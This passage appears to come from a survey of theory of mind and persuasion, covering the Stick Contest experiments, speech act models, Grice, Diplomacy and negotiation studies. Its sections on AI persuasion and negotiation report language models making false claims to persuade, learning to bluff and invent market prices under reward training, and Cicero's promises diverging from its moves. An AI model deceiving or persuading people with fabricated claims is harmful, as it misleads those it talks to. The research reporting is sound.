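Barnett and colleagues tested this with evidence whose strength anyone can measure. In their Stick Contest, a judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Each contestant reveals one stick. A 6-inch stick from the "longer" contestant does support "longer", but only weakly.

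Of the 804 people recruited, 723 finished the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first looked at an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and picked the one that each contestant would show. Then, as judges, they saw one stick from a hidden set and gave their opinion on a slider from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

Of the 723 people, 485 had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw the weakest favourable evidence, a 6-inch stick from the "longer" contestant or a 4-inch stick from the "shorter" one, their average judgement moved against the contestant, to 34.7. The same evidence left the other 238 at an average of 50.1.

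### A listener who allows for the speaker's motive

To explain this, Barnett and colleagues extended the rational speech act model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. The model starts from a literal listener, L₀, who takes every utterance at face value. After hearing utterance u, this listener's belief in a possible world w is

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

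A speaker chooses what to say by predicting its effect on the literal listener. In most versions of the model, the speaker only wants to inform, and the best utterance is the one that makes the listener surest of the true world. Barnett and colleagues add a second aim, which is to make the listener believe w*, whether or not it is true:

S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(w | u) + β × ln L₀(w* | u)]).

Here α is the speaker's precision, as in quantal response, and β is the strength of the speaker's agenda. A pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from the utterance to the world:

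L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w).

In the Stick Contest, a contestant reveals the length of exactly one stick whichever one they show, so every choice serves the first aim equally well. When α = 1, the probability that a contestant shows a given stick is proportional to L₀(w* | u)^β.

A smaller invented contest shows how this makes weak evidence backfire. There are three sticks, each equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8 inches long, so the judge starts with a belief of 0.5 that the average is above 5 inches. The "longer" contestant shows a 6. The average is then above 5 only if the other two sticks add up to at least 10, which happens in 10 of the 16 possible combinations, so a literal judge's belief rises to 0.63.

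If the judge is sure that the contestant always shows the longest stick, a 6 rules out any 8. Only 19 of the 64 possible sets have a 6 as their longest stick, and the average is above 5 in only 4 of those, so belief falls to 0.21. An agenda of β = 2 lies between these extremes. A contestant with sticks of 2, 4 and 6 shows the 6 about 69% of the time, while one with 4, 6 and 8 shows it only 33% of the time, so seeing a 6 is a mild sign of a short set.

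| Stick from the "longer" contestant | Literal judge (β = 0) | Agenda of β = 2 | Always shows the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 inches | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 inches | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 8 inches | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The sceptical judge has the second-order thought that the contestant wants them to believe the sticks are long. A speaker can reason one step further and, if the judge were unsure of the speaker's agenda, might hold back the strongest evidence to seem neutral, much as the kettle promoter admits to a short cord. Barnett and colleagues think that some people who expected weaker sticks may have been reasoning this way.

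### How well the rivals fit

The main competitors were anchor-and-adjust models, which do not represent the speaker. In these models, people compare evidence with a reference point R and change their belief by η × (strength − R). If strength runs from 0 for a 5-inch stick to 1 for a 9-inch stick, a 6-inch stick has a strength of 0.25. With η = 0.5 and R = 0.4, a 6-inch stick lowers belief from 0.5 to 0.43, and a 9-inch stick raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. These models therefore also produce a weak evidence effect.

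The table gives each model's score on a measure of fit that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and each has a standard error of 9 or 10.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Anchor-and-adjust, neutral reference point | 57.7 |
| Anchor-and-adjust, minimum acceptable strength | −13.3 |
| Speech act model, same agenda assumed by everyone | −13.3 |
| Speech act model, mixture of literal and pragmatic listeners | −10.5 |
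| Speech act model, mixture depends on which stick a person expected | −16.4 |

The simplest speech act model only ties with the minimum-strength model. The best speech act model leads by about 3 points, which is small relative to those standard errors, and it was the only model that used people's answers from the first phase. A minimum-strength model whose threshold depended on the same answers might have done as well. The difference between the two groups of participants is better evidence for the speech act account, because an account that does not model the speaker would not predict it. This evidence is still correlational, since Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, and they acknowledge that the groups may have differed in attention or motivation.

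The difference also doesn't prove that judges were thinking about minds. A judge could rely on the rule "contestants show their longest stick" without asking what contestants want. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes a similar case in science, where reporting bias alone can make weak evidence lower a perfectly rational reader's belief in a hypothesis. If stronger experiments were easy to run and the hypothesis were true, somebody would probably have published a strong result. The reader has to know how results get published but doesn't have to attribute an agenda to any scientist. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could replace the contestant with a machine that always displays the longest stick. If judges were just as sceptical of the machine, the rule would be enough to explain their scepticism, at least when contestants have no reason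 to break it.

### Meaning as an intention to be recognised

The speech act model builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 argument that to mean something is to intend to produce an effect in hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. In one of his examples, a man leaves somebody else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. Like the snack thief's crumbs, the handkerchief may produce a belief, but the man doesn't mean anything by it, because his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention. A witness who tells the detective that the owner did it, however, wants the detective to recognise what the witness is trying to get across.

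Grice's account also covers what people leave out. If a referee writes only that James has very good handwriting, readers conclude that James has no better qualities to mention. They draw this conclusion only if they think the referee knows James well, which suggests they are considering the referee's mind.

On this view, even small talk requires deep nesting. Someone who says that it is raining must think "she will recognise that I intend her to believe that it is raining", which is a third-order thought. Small children talk, but they don't appear to be capable of thoughts like this. *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* (Rakoczy and Behne, 2019) calls this a fundamental puzzle that many researchers believed they had solved and that may now be returning.

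Bart Geurts, a philosopher of language, proposed in 2019 that communication is based on commitments. When Ann tells Bob that the shop is open, she commits to him that she will act consistently with its being open. Bob is entitled to rely on that and can hold her responsible if the shop is shut. A promise is the same kind of commitment, but it also sets a goal. Commitments are social relations, like debts, and can exist even if neither person is thinking about the other's mind.

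Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, defended a Gricean view. He cited non-verbal experiments that found signs of mind-reading in toddlers and infants, and the order in which children's abilities appear. Children manage direct requests before indirect ones, then learn to deceive and detect deception, and later master irony. This is roughly what one would expect if communication depended on a gradually improving ability to read minds, though Harris does not consider the evidence conclusive.

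His other argument is that a commitment has no effect on what the speaker and hearer do if neither of them knows about it. Suppose Ann has committed herself to the shop being open, but she and Bob both misremember her as having said it was shut. They will both stay at home. Speakers therefore have reason to care more about what their hearers believe, including what they believe about the commitments, than about the commitments themselves.

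Commitments can explain why people trust a seller who would have to give a refund, but not why weak evidence makes people sceptical in the Stick Contest. A contestant who reveals a 6-inch stick is committed only to its being 6 inches long, which is true, and hasn't promised to show the longest one. The scepticism comes from thinking about why the contestant chose that stick, or at least about how contestants choose. People may rely on commitments in most conversations and start to consider motives when they know the speaker has something to gain.

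### Silence as bad news

If weak evidence suggests that nothing stronger exists, offering no evidence should look even worse. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately worked out the consequences when sellers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can choose whether to display them.

1. If no restaurant displays its score, diners assume the average, 3. Restaurants with a 4 or 5 gain by displaying theirs.
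2. Diners who realise this assume that a restaurant with no score on display has a 2 on average, so restaurants with a 3 display theirs.
3. The average of the rest is now 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 display theirs.

Only restaurants with a 1 have no reason to display their score, so diners assume that any restaurant hiding its score has a 1. Economists call this unravelling. As in the guessing game, each step requires one more belief about how others are reasoning, so the result can fail if people stop early. If diners stop at step 2, they value a restaurant with a hidden score at 2, and a restaurant with a 1 gains by hiding its score.

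*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction with a simple game in which senders could reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

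This result supports the recursive theory for senders, who need only a first-order thought such as "they will guess too high if I keep quiet." For receivers, the theory predicts deeper reasoning than people actually do. Similarly, in the stolen-snack experiments, the recursive model explained the thieves better than the detectives. Even the improvement with feedback may not involve thinking about senders, since a receiver can learn from experience that silence usually goes with bad news.

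The judges in the Stick Contest seem more sceptical than these receivers, perhaps because the experimenters had just asked them which stick each contestant would show, and because silence is easier to overlook than a short stick. Barnett and colleagues don't suggest that people reason about speakers spontaneously.

### Persuading with more facts

If readers often fail to think about the persuader, the persuader may also be able to succeed without thinking much about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) measured how much it helps a chatbot to know whom it is talking to. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The study compared their agreement with a position afterwards,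 on a 100-point scale, with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

They tried three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with details such as age and party. In the third, a separate model with the same information picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

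Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect by 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experience, depend more on understanding the other person, and both did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation.

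The extra facts were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Personalisation had only a small effect, but the models may still have adapted to the people they were talking to. Every conversation gave them a chance to respond to objections, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. But a conversation also has room for more claims, so this comparison can't show how much responding to objections helped.

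*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Professional canvassers, half of whom had already had about 10,000 or more such conversations, moved them by 6.9 points.

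The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer is that making more claims raises the chance that people will come across an argument that appeals to them. If so, quantity can make up for not knowing the reader. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of moving a given person. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who understood the person well enough to double each claim's chance to 10% would reach only 72% with 12 claims.

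The people being persuaded showed little of the scepticism seen in the Stick Contest. How strongly they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4.

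Counting claims is a strong alternative to modelling minds for forecasting how persuasive a type of speaker will be on average, but it is much less useful for predicting which claims a speaker will make or which will matter to a particular reader.

### Planning around what the target knows

Sharing more facts can backfire when some of them help the other side. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames built around this problem. The persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals and knows how each would affect three things, such as safety, the speed of AI development and public trust. The target knows only five of these nine facts. Hearing two particular facts will win the target over, but hearing all nine will lead it to a proposal the persuader doesn't want.

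In one game, the target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers proposal C. If the persuader mentions that A increases speed and C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader adds that B increases speed and trust, the target chooses B. A persuader who reveals facts at random succeeds at most about 7.5% of the time.

The target was a program that chose rationally and answered questions truthfully, but gave no information unless asked. Persuaders could see the program's information and preferences in the revealed condition, while in the hidden condition they had to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones. People won 22% of the revealed games and 29% of the hidden ones.

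Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model that is also now outdated, and then replaced the program with human targets. Some targets played a role with values the experimenters assigned, and others followed their own values.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
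|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the target was the program and its mind was hidden, o3 shared about twice as many facts as human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. When the targets were people with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded half of them. The same information would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

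Gullibility doesn't fully explain this. People with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. People also volunteered what they wanted to know, so persuaders didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, whereas a person could switch to the persuader's choice without losing anything. The results with human targets come from only 18 to 62 games per cell, and o3's failure against the program could reflect poor planning or memory as much as poor theory of mind. But the results with people still show that a model can be persuasive without finding out what its target thinks.

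AI systems can also change what others believe without arguing with them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs that they had to produce in characters in a simulated building by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that the clock is in the cupboard, a model can put it there while he watches, send him out and then move the clock. Some goals were second-order, such as making Olivia believe that Liam believes something.

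Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief, and the percentages are for those 440. The models also answered ordinary questions about who believed what in matching stories, to compare understanding a belief with producing it.

| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

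Three of these 2025 models could usually say what a character would believe but often failed to produce that belief, while GPT-5 did both equally well. GPT-5 was also the only model that beat the 40 human participants, although its success varied more across settings such as a hotel or a military base. Both people and models were less successful at producing false beliefs than true ones.

GPT-5's success doesn't conflict with o3's failure in MindGames. The models in the simulated building controlled everything the characters saw, so they didn't need to find anything out, as in MindGames' revealed condition. The targets in both studies were also unusually trusting. Liam never wonders why somebody sent him out of the room, and the program in MindGames accepts every fact it is given. A judge in the Stick Contest would want to know why the persuader mentioned only two facts.

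## Negotiation: bargaining experiments and the game of Diplomacy

A persuader in MindGames wants a particular outcome and has to decide which facts to reveal, while a negotiator also has something to give up. Two campers dividing food and firewood can both do well if one is hungry and the other is cold, but each has a reason to hide which items matter less to them. An offer is a clue to what the person making it wants, and a negotiator who realises this can choose offers partly for what they reveal.

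### Trading chips to reach a hidden goal

In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) simulated negotiators playing Colored Trails, a board game on a five-by-five grid of coloured tiles, to find out how each order of theory of mind affects their offers. Each player starts in the middle with four coloured chips and gives up a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. Each has a goal three or four steps away that the other player doesn't know. Players earn 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, the two players take turns proposing how to redistribute their eight chips. Either can accept an offer, make a different one or walk away, in which case both keep their original chips. Both players lose one point for each round of offers.

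Suppose a player can take two of the three steps to the goal and would have two grey chips left over, for a score of 300. The player needs a white chip to reach the goal, and the partner has three. Trading one grey chip for two white ones would raise the player's score to 900, and trading two grey chips for one white one would raise it to 800.

To choose between these offers, a zero-order negotiator counts how often partners have accepted offers that gave away and asked for the same numbers of chips. If they accepted 220 of 250 two-for-one offers (88%), offering two grey chips for one white one has an expected gain of 0.88 × 500 = 440 points. The greedier offer gains 600 points if accepted, so it is better only if partners accept such offers more than 73% of the time. The negotiator does not consider what the partner wants the chips for.

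A first-order negotiator considers what the partner's goal might be. The player can reach its own goal with nothing left over by offering either two grey chips for one white one, or two grey chips and a black one for two white ones. It has no preference between these offers, but the partner would prefer the first only if its goal were in the bottom right corner, so the second is more likely to succeed. The player can also infer something about the partner's goal from the partner's offers. If the partner offers a grey chip for the black one, its goal probably isn't in the bottom left corner, because the trade would then gain it only 50 points, and it could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead.

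A second-order negotiator considers what its partner will infer from its offers. In one example, a first-order partner could rule out five of the 12 possible goal locations after seeing one offer, but only two after seeing another. The negotiator can make the more revealing offer to get help reaching its goal, or it can exaggerate the value of the chips it already has by making an offer that suggests the wrong goal. It chooses the offer it expects to bring the better outcome.

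These negotiators keep a degree of confidence in each order of theory of mind and adjust it according to how well that order explains the partner's offers, rather than assuming that the partner reasons exactly one order below them. They can therefore fall back on simple acceptance rates, which the sceptical receiver in the ultimatum game could not do.

### Where the gains stop

Each pair of simulated negotiators played 1,000 scored games on changing boards, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Two zero-order negotiators did surprisingly well, gaining more than 400 points between them in the best case. To do this, both had to adjust their offers to the partner's behaviour at a moderate speed. Either could do better by adjusting more slowly and waiting for the other to give way. If neither adjusted at all, they repeated the same offers until the game ended and only lost points. De Weerd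 and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

A first-order negotiator prevents the breakdown by making concessions that a stubborn zero-order partner doesn't make, so the zero-order partner ends up with the larger share. A second-order negotiator does no better than a first-order one against a zero-order partner, but when it faces a first-order partner it typically earns more than that partner, whichever of them makes the opening offer. Two second-order negotiators divide the gains about evenly, and the strategy that is best for each also produces the largest total.

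That total is still smaller than the best total for two zero-order negotiators. Second-order negotiators often open with an offer they expect the partner to refuse, hoping for a useful counteroffer, and this takes time. The simulations therefore show that theory of mind makes agreement more stable and that the second order helps against partners who have some theory of mind themselves, but not that theory of mind creates more value to share. In an earlier version of the game with a single offer per game, the same researchers found no benefit beyond the second order. In later simulations, de Weerd found that theory of mind helped more when more features of the environment changed over time, because negotiators without it had more trouble predicting the others.

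De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each, eight against each of three computer partners with zero-, first- and second-order theory of mind. The students did not know that the partners' reasoning differed. On average they scored 60 points more than the zero-order partner, 50 points less than the first-order one and about the same as the second-order one. According to a third-order program's analysis of their offers, the students' play was significantly more like second-order reasoning when their partner was a second-order reasoner.

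The researchers conclude that people use second-order theory of mind spontaneously when their partner does. But the program could choose among only three kinds of reasoning, and the second-order partner's opening offers were less generous than the others', so a student who simply responded to a tough offer with one of their own might have looked like a second-order reasoner.

### What campers learn about each other

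People usually negotiate in words as well as offers. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 conversations in which two people played neighbours at a campsite and divided packages of food, water and firewood. Each person had a private ranking of the three goods. After every round of conversation, graduate students recorded what each camper seemed to want and what each seemed to think the other wanted.

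In one conversation, neither camper reveals anything for two rounds. The second camper then says they really need food and asks for three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water. According to the labels, the first camper now thinks the second wants food most and firewood next. A round later, the second camper gives up one package of food but still wants all the firewood, and the label changes to firewood first. The first-order negotiator in Colored Trails makes the same inference, but here people make it from a mixture of words and offers.

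In the benchmark, language models have to supply the labels. A 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly ranked all of a camper's priorities 63% of the time, and what the camper thought the other's priorities were 58% of the time. People scored 91% on both. GPT-4 tracked the campers' beliefs correctly through a whole conversation only 14% of the time, compared with 75% for people. GPT-4's scores are several model generations out of date, and the labels are now more interesting.

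In the conversation above, the label for what one camper thinks the other wants always matches the label for what the other wants. Both campers read the same messages, so the annotators' best guess about a person's priorities is also their best guess about what the partner has concluded. A reader can therefore answer the question about one camper's belief by working out only what the other camper wants, which is the kind of shortcut that You and colleagues found in other tests. The labels are also based on what the conversation reveals, not on secret priorities. If a camper convincingly pretended to need water, they would presumably be labeled as wanting water. So the labels record what a trusting partner would believe, and they can't be used to test whether a reader sees through a bluff.

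The labels for desires and beliefs do help explain why people write what they write. Chan and colleagues asked models to identify the tactic behind each message, such as showing empathy or asking about the other person's priorities. Claude 2.1, another 2023 model, scored 27 out of 100 without the labels and 35 with them. The other five models also improved. This is modest support for version (a), although the labels may have helped just by summarising the conversation.

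### Practice in anticipating the other side

Identifying the other side's priorities helps a negotiator only if it leads to better offers. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter language model that tended to give in at the first sign of resistance. One version was trained to imitate negotiations by GPT-5.2, a larger model. Another was also trained to imitate GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which contained a guess about what the other side wanted, then the chosen move, then a prediction of the other side's response.

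Separately, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that leads to good results more likely. They rewarded it only for the final deal and did not require it to reason about the other side. The table gives average results on a scale from 0 to 1 for four kinds of negotiation.

| Training | Dividing items | Campsite | Craigslist price | Job contract | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
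| None | 0.589 | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.476 | 0.454 |
| None, but told to write such reasoning | 0.575 | 0.391 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.353 |
| Imitating moves | 0.580 | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| Imitating moves and reasoning | 0.596 | 0.512 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.546 |
| Rewards for the final deal | 0.656 | 0.503 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.584 |

Imitating the reasoning helped in all four settings. Training with rewards for the final deal did better still in three of them, but this comparison is rough because the last row comes from a separate evaluation in which the untrained model averaged 0.464. The Craigslist model in that row had also imitated demonstrations before learning from rewards.

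Versions of the model that predicted the other side's response more accurately also negotiated better. Training raised the accuracy of these predictions from 54% to about 84%. Accuracy in guessing what the other side wanted showed little relationship with results, but it started at 62% and rose only to between 63% and 71%, so it may have varied too little to show one. Training one model to write only the guess and another to write only the prediction would be a better test of which ability matters.

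Hua and colleagues count both abilities as theory of mind, but the one linked to success, predicting a response, doesn't always require attributing mental states to anyone. The zero-order negotiator in Colored Trails, for example, predicts whether a partner will accept by counting past cases.

### Bluffing learned from results

Rewards alone can also teach a negotiator to bluff. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues reported on neural networks that negotiated over books, hats and balls in the item-dividing game that Hua and colleagues later used. The networks had no explicit model of the other side, but those trained on the results of their negotiations learned to feign interest in items worthless to them so that they could later concede those items.

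An example with invented values shows why rewards would favour this. Ann and Bob are dividing a book, two hats and a ball. Ann values each hat at 4 points, the ball at 2 and the book at nothing. Bob values the book at 4 points, each hat at 3 and the ball at nothing. If Ann admits that she doesn't want the book, Bob gets it without conceding anything, they split the hats and Ann takes the ball, so she gets 6 points and Bob gets 7. If she pretends to want the book and then gives it up in exchange for both hats, she still takes the ball and gets 10 points, while Bob gets 4. If Ann were a network in training, the 10 points would make everything she had written in that negotiation more likely next time, including the false claim about the book.

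This explanation is a serious rival to the recursive one, in which Ann pretends to want the book because she expects Bob to believe her and give something up in return. The networks may still have represented something about the other side, since training on results could have produced such a representation without anyone asking for it, as in the matrix games. But the designers didn't need to supply one for the networks to bluff.

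Hua and colleagues found similar learning. In one buying task, the untrained model revealed its highest acceptable price in 62% of its opening messages, and its first offers averaged 96% of that price. After training with rewards, it almost never revealed the price, and its first offers averaged 36% of it. In the Craigslist task, imitation training raised the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices from 4% to 30%. The model had no information about market prices, so it made some of them up.

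Skills learned this way may be specific to the kind of negotiation used in training. Training on Craigslist prices raised the score on the other buying task from 0.17 to 0.49, but slightly lowered the score on job contracts. Training to schedule meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. A general understanding of what other people want would presumably transfer better. The model's small size was not the obstacle, since it could learn all the tasks if it trained on them in a suitable order.

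Learning from results also depends on who the other side is. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out that programs that learn by negotiating with copies of themselves can develop a private language that people can't understand, even while they score well. The researchers had seen a related failure in Diplomacy without messages, where a program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people because it had learned habits that its human allies did not share.

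### Cicero's plans and messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player rarely has enough force to advance alone, so players arrange help in private one-on-one conversations. Everyone then submits their moves at the same time, and no promise is binding. The messages therefore record how players tried to influence each other, and the moves show what they did afterwards.

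Bakhtin and colleagues, a team at Meta, built a program called Cicero that plays the full game, including the messages. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on 40,408 games that people had played on a website, which included about 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from the board, the earlier messages and other details of the game. A model trained only this way would write messages that sounded like a player's but followed no plan, so the team gave each message an intent, the set of moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if neither wrote anything more.

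The records don't include intents, and the moves players went on to make are a poor substitute, because liars' moves contradict their messages and honest players change their plans after later messages. To handle the lies, the team trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases in which an automatic lie detector judged the player truthful. To handle changes of plan, they showed this model each conversation only up to the message in question and added an invented reply that agreed to it.

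In one example, England asks whether France wants support in Belgium, France answers that its army there is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. The inferred intent is that France moves to Holland with England's support. On a small test set, the inferred intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The method labels a lie with the intent the sender would have had if the message were sincere. Cicero's language model therefore learned to write what an honest player with a given plan would write.

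During a game, Cicero needs a plan of its own, and for that it has to predict the other players' moves. It starts with a model that imitates human players and takes account of the messages. Imitation alone can go wrong, partly because it can learn misleading associations between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore adjusts the imitation model's predictions towards moves that would benefit the player. If h(a) is the imitation model's probability for move a, and u(a) is the value of that move to the player given what everyone else is likely to do, the adjusted probability is

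P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(u(a) / s),

where s is the strength of the anchor to human play. A large s keeps the prediction close to imitation, and a small s moves it towards the most profitable move. If h were the same for every move, this would be the quantal response formula from the matrix games, with 1/s as the player's precision.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model predicts that England will withdraw with probability 0.8 and attack with probability 0.2, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With s = 0.1, the weight of attacking becomes 0.2 × e^(0.1/0.1) = 0.54, so the probability of an attack rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.8) = 0.40. With s = 1, it rises only to 0.22. Cicero repeats the calculation for each player, updating what each expects the others to do, until the predictions settle.

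In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and prepares to defend. If England agrees on condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

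Cicero's language model writes each message to fit an intent, which consists of a move for Cicero and a move for the recipient. Cicero's move is the one it actually plans to make. The recipient's move is the one that helps Cicero most among those the recipient is reasonably likely to make. Several filters then discard bad messages. One removes messages that would make the intended moves less likely. Another estimates how each message would change the other players' moves and removes those that would leave Cicero worse off, such as a message telling a neighbour about an attack on it.

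### How Cicero did, and how deeply it modelled others

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It won an average of 25.8% of the points in a game, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. The opponents didn't know they were playing against a program until the research was over.

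Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how well the language model predicted messages that people had written. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next piece of a word. It was 8.02 for a model that saw only the conversation, 7.94 for one that also saw the board and 7.70 for one that had intents as well. Adding intents makes a message of 20 such pieces about 1.8 times as probable. Some of this improvement is hindsight, because the model that inferred each intent had already read the message, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that intentions help to predict strategic text.

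Cicero's model of other players is shallow in some ways. It predicts England's move using only the messages it has exchanged with England, so it does not assume England knows about a plan it has made with Germany. The same calculation includes probabilities for Cicero's own moves, based on that conversation. These amount to a guess about what England expects Cicero to do, which is second-order reasoning, though only about moves.

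Cicero doesn't estimate how much England trusts it or explicitly predict whether a message is a lie. It calculates whether breaking a promise would benefit the player who made it. It considers messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, so unlike the trustee in the trust game, it can't give something up now to be trusted later. The repeated calculation works much like a quantal response equilibrium, so it doesn't need a long chain of beliefs.

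Cicero could still mislead people. It replanned each time it sent or received a message, so a promise that matched its plan at the start of a turn might not match its final move. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this would not be deception unless Cicero had intended the recipient to rely on a false belief, though the effect on the recipient would be much the same.

It isn't clear how much the conversations contributed to Cicero's results. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), removed some of Cicero's ability to communicate and found that it won just as well. They describe it as better than human players at strategy, while the best human players also master communication. Cicero's success is therefore good evidence that modelling how people move is useful, but weaker evidence that modelling how they interpret its messages was important.

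### Lies in Diplomacy

The online games that Cicero learned from don't record which messages were lies. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues collected this information by having senders mark whether each of their messages was a lie and receivers mark whether they believed it. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the resulting dataset has about 17,000 messages, and Peskov and colleagues used it to develop a model for detecting lies.

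The sender's and receiver's labels together provide information that a record of moves doesn't. Suppose Austria promises to support Italy and then doesn't. Austria may have lied, or it may have changed its mind after hearing from Russia, and only its own label can distinguish the two. Italy's label shows whether Italy believed the promise. The moves don't show this either, since Italy might have doubted the promise but acted on it because it had no better option.

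Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for lies without asking the players which messages were lies. They annotated messages from human games with abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom, and trained a system to extract the players' goals from it. They then compared what players said with what they did. They define persuasion as using words to convince someone to do something, and deception as saying something to change what another person believes.

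This comparison can find a broken promise without any theory of mind, by checking the promised move against the actual one. It can't tell a lie from a change of plan, which is the opposite weakness to that of the players' labels. It also works only once the moves are known, which is too late for Italy. Before then, Italy has to judge the promise by what Austria would gain from breaking it, as Cicero does, or by Austria's past behaviour. Neither requires more than one step of reasoning about Austria. Italy needs a further step if Austria has kept several small promises in order to be believed about a large one.

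## Language models: what text-trained predictors represent about other minds

Cicero's designers labelled each message with an intent and wrote a separate program to work out what the other players would do. Most language models have neither these labels nor such a program. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which rarely comes with a record of what its writers believed or wanted. Version (b) of the claim about recursion holds that any accurate predictor must compute something equivalent to nested agents, so these models are the natural place to look for that computation.

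### Why predicting text rewards guesses about the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can predict the next word better by inferring what the writer believes and wants. In his account, a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then writes words that carry it out. The model receives only the words, but they are evidence of the beliefs and desires, which also shape the words that come next. For example, to continue a text that begins by offering the best evidence that a vegetable is sentient, a model needs to infer what else such an author would believe, and knowledge of plants helps little.

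If t is the type of author, the best prediction is

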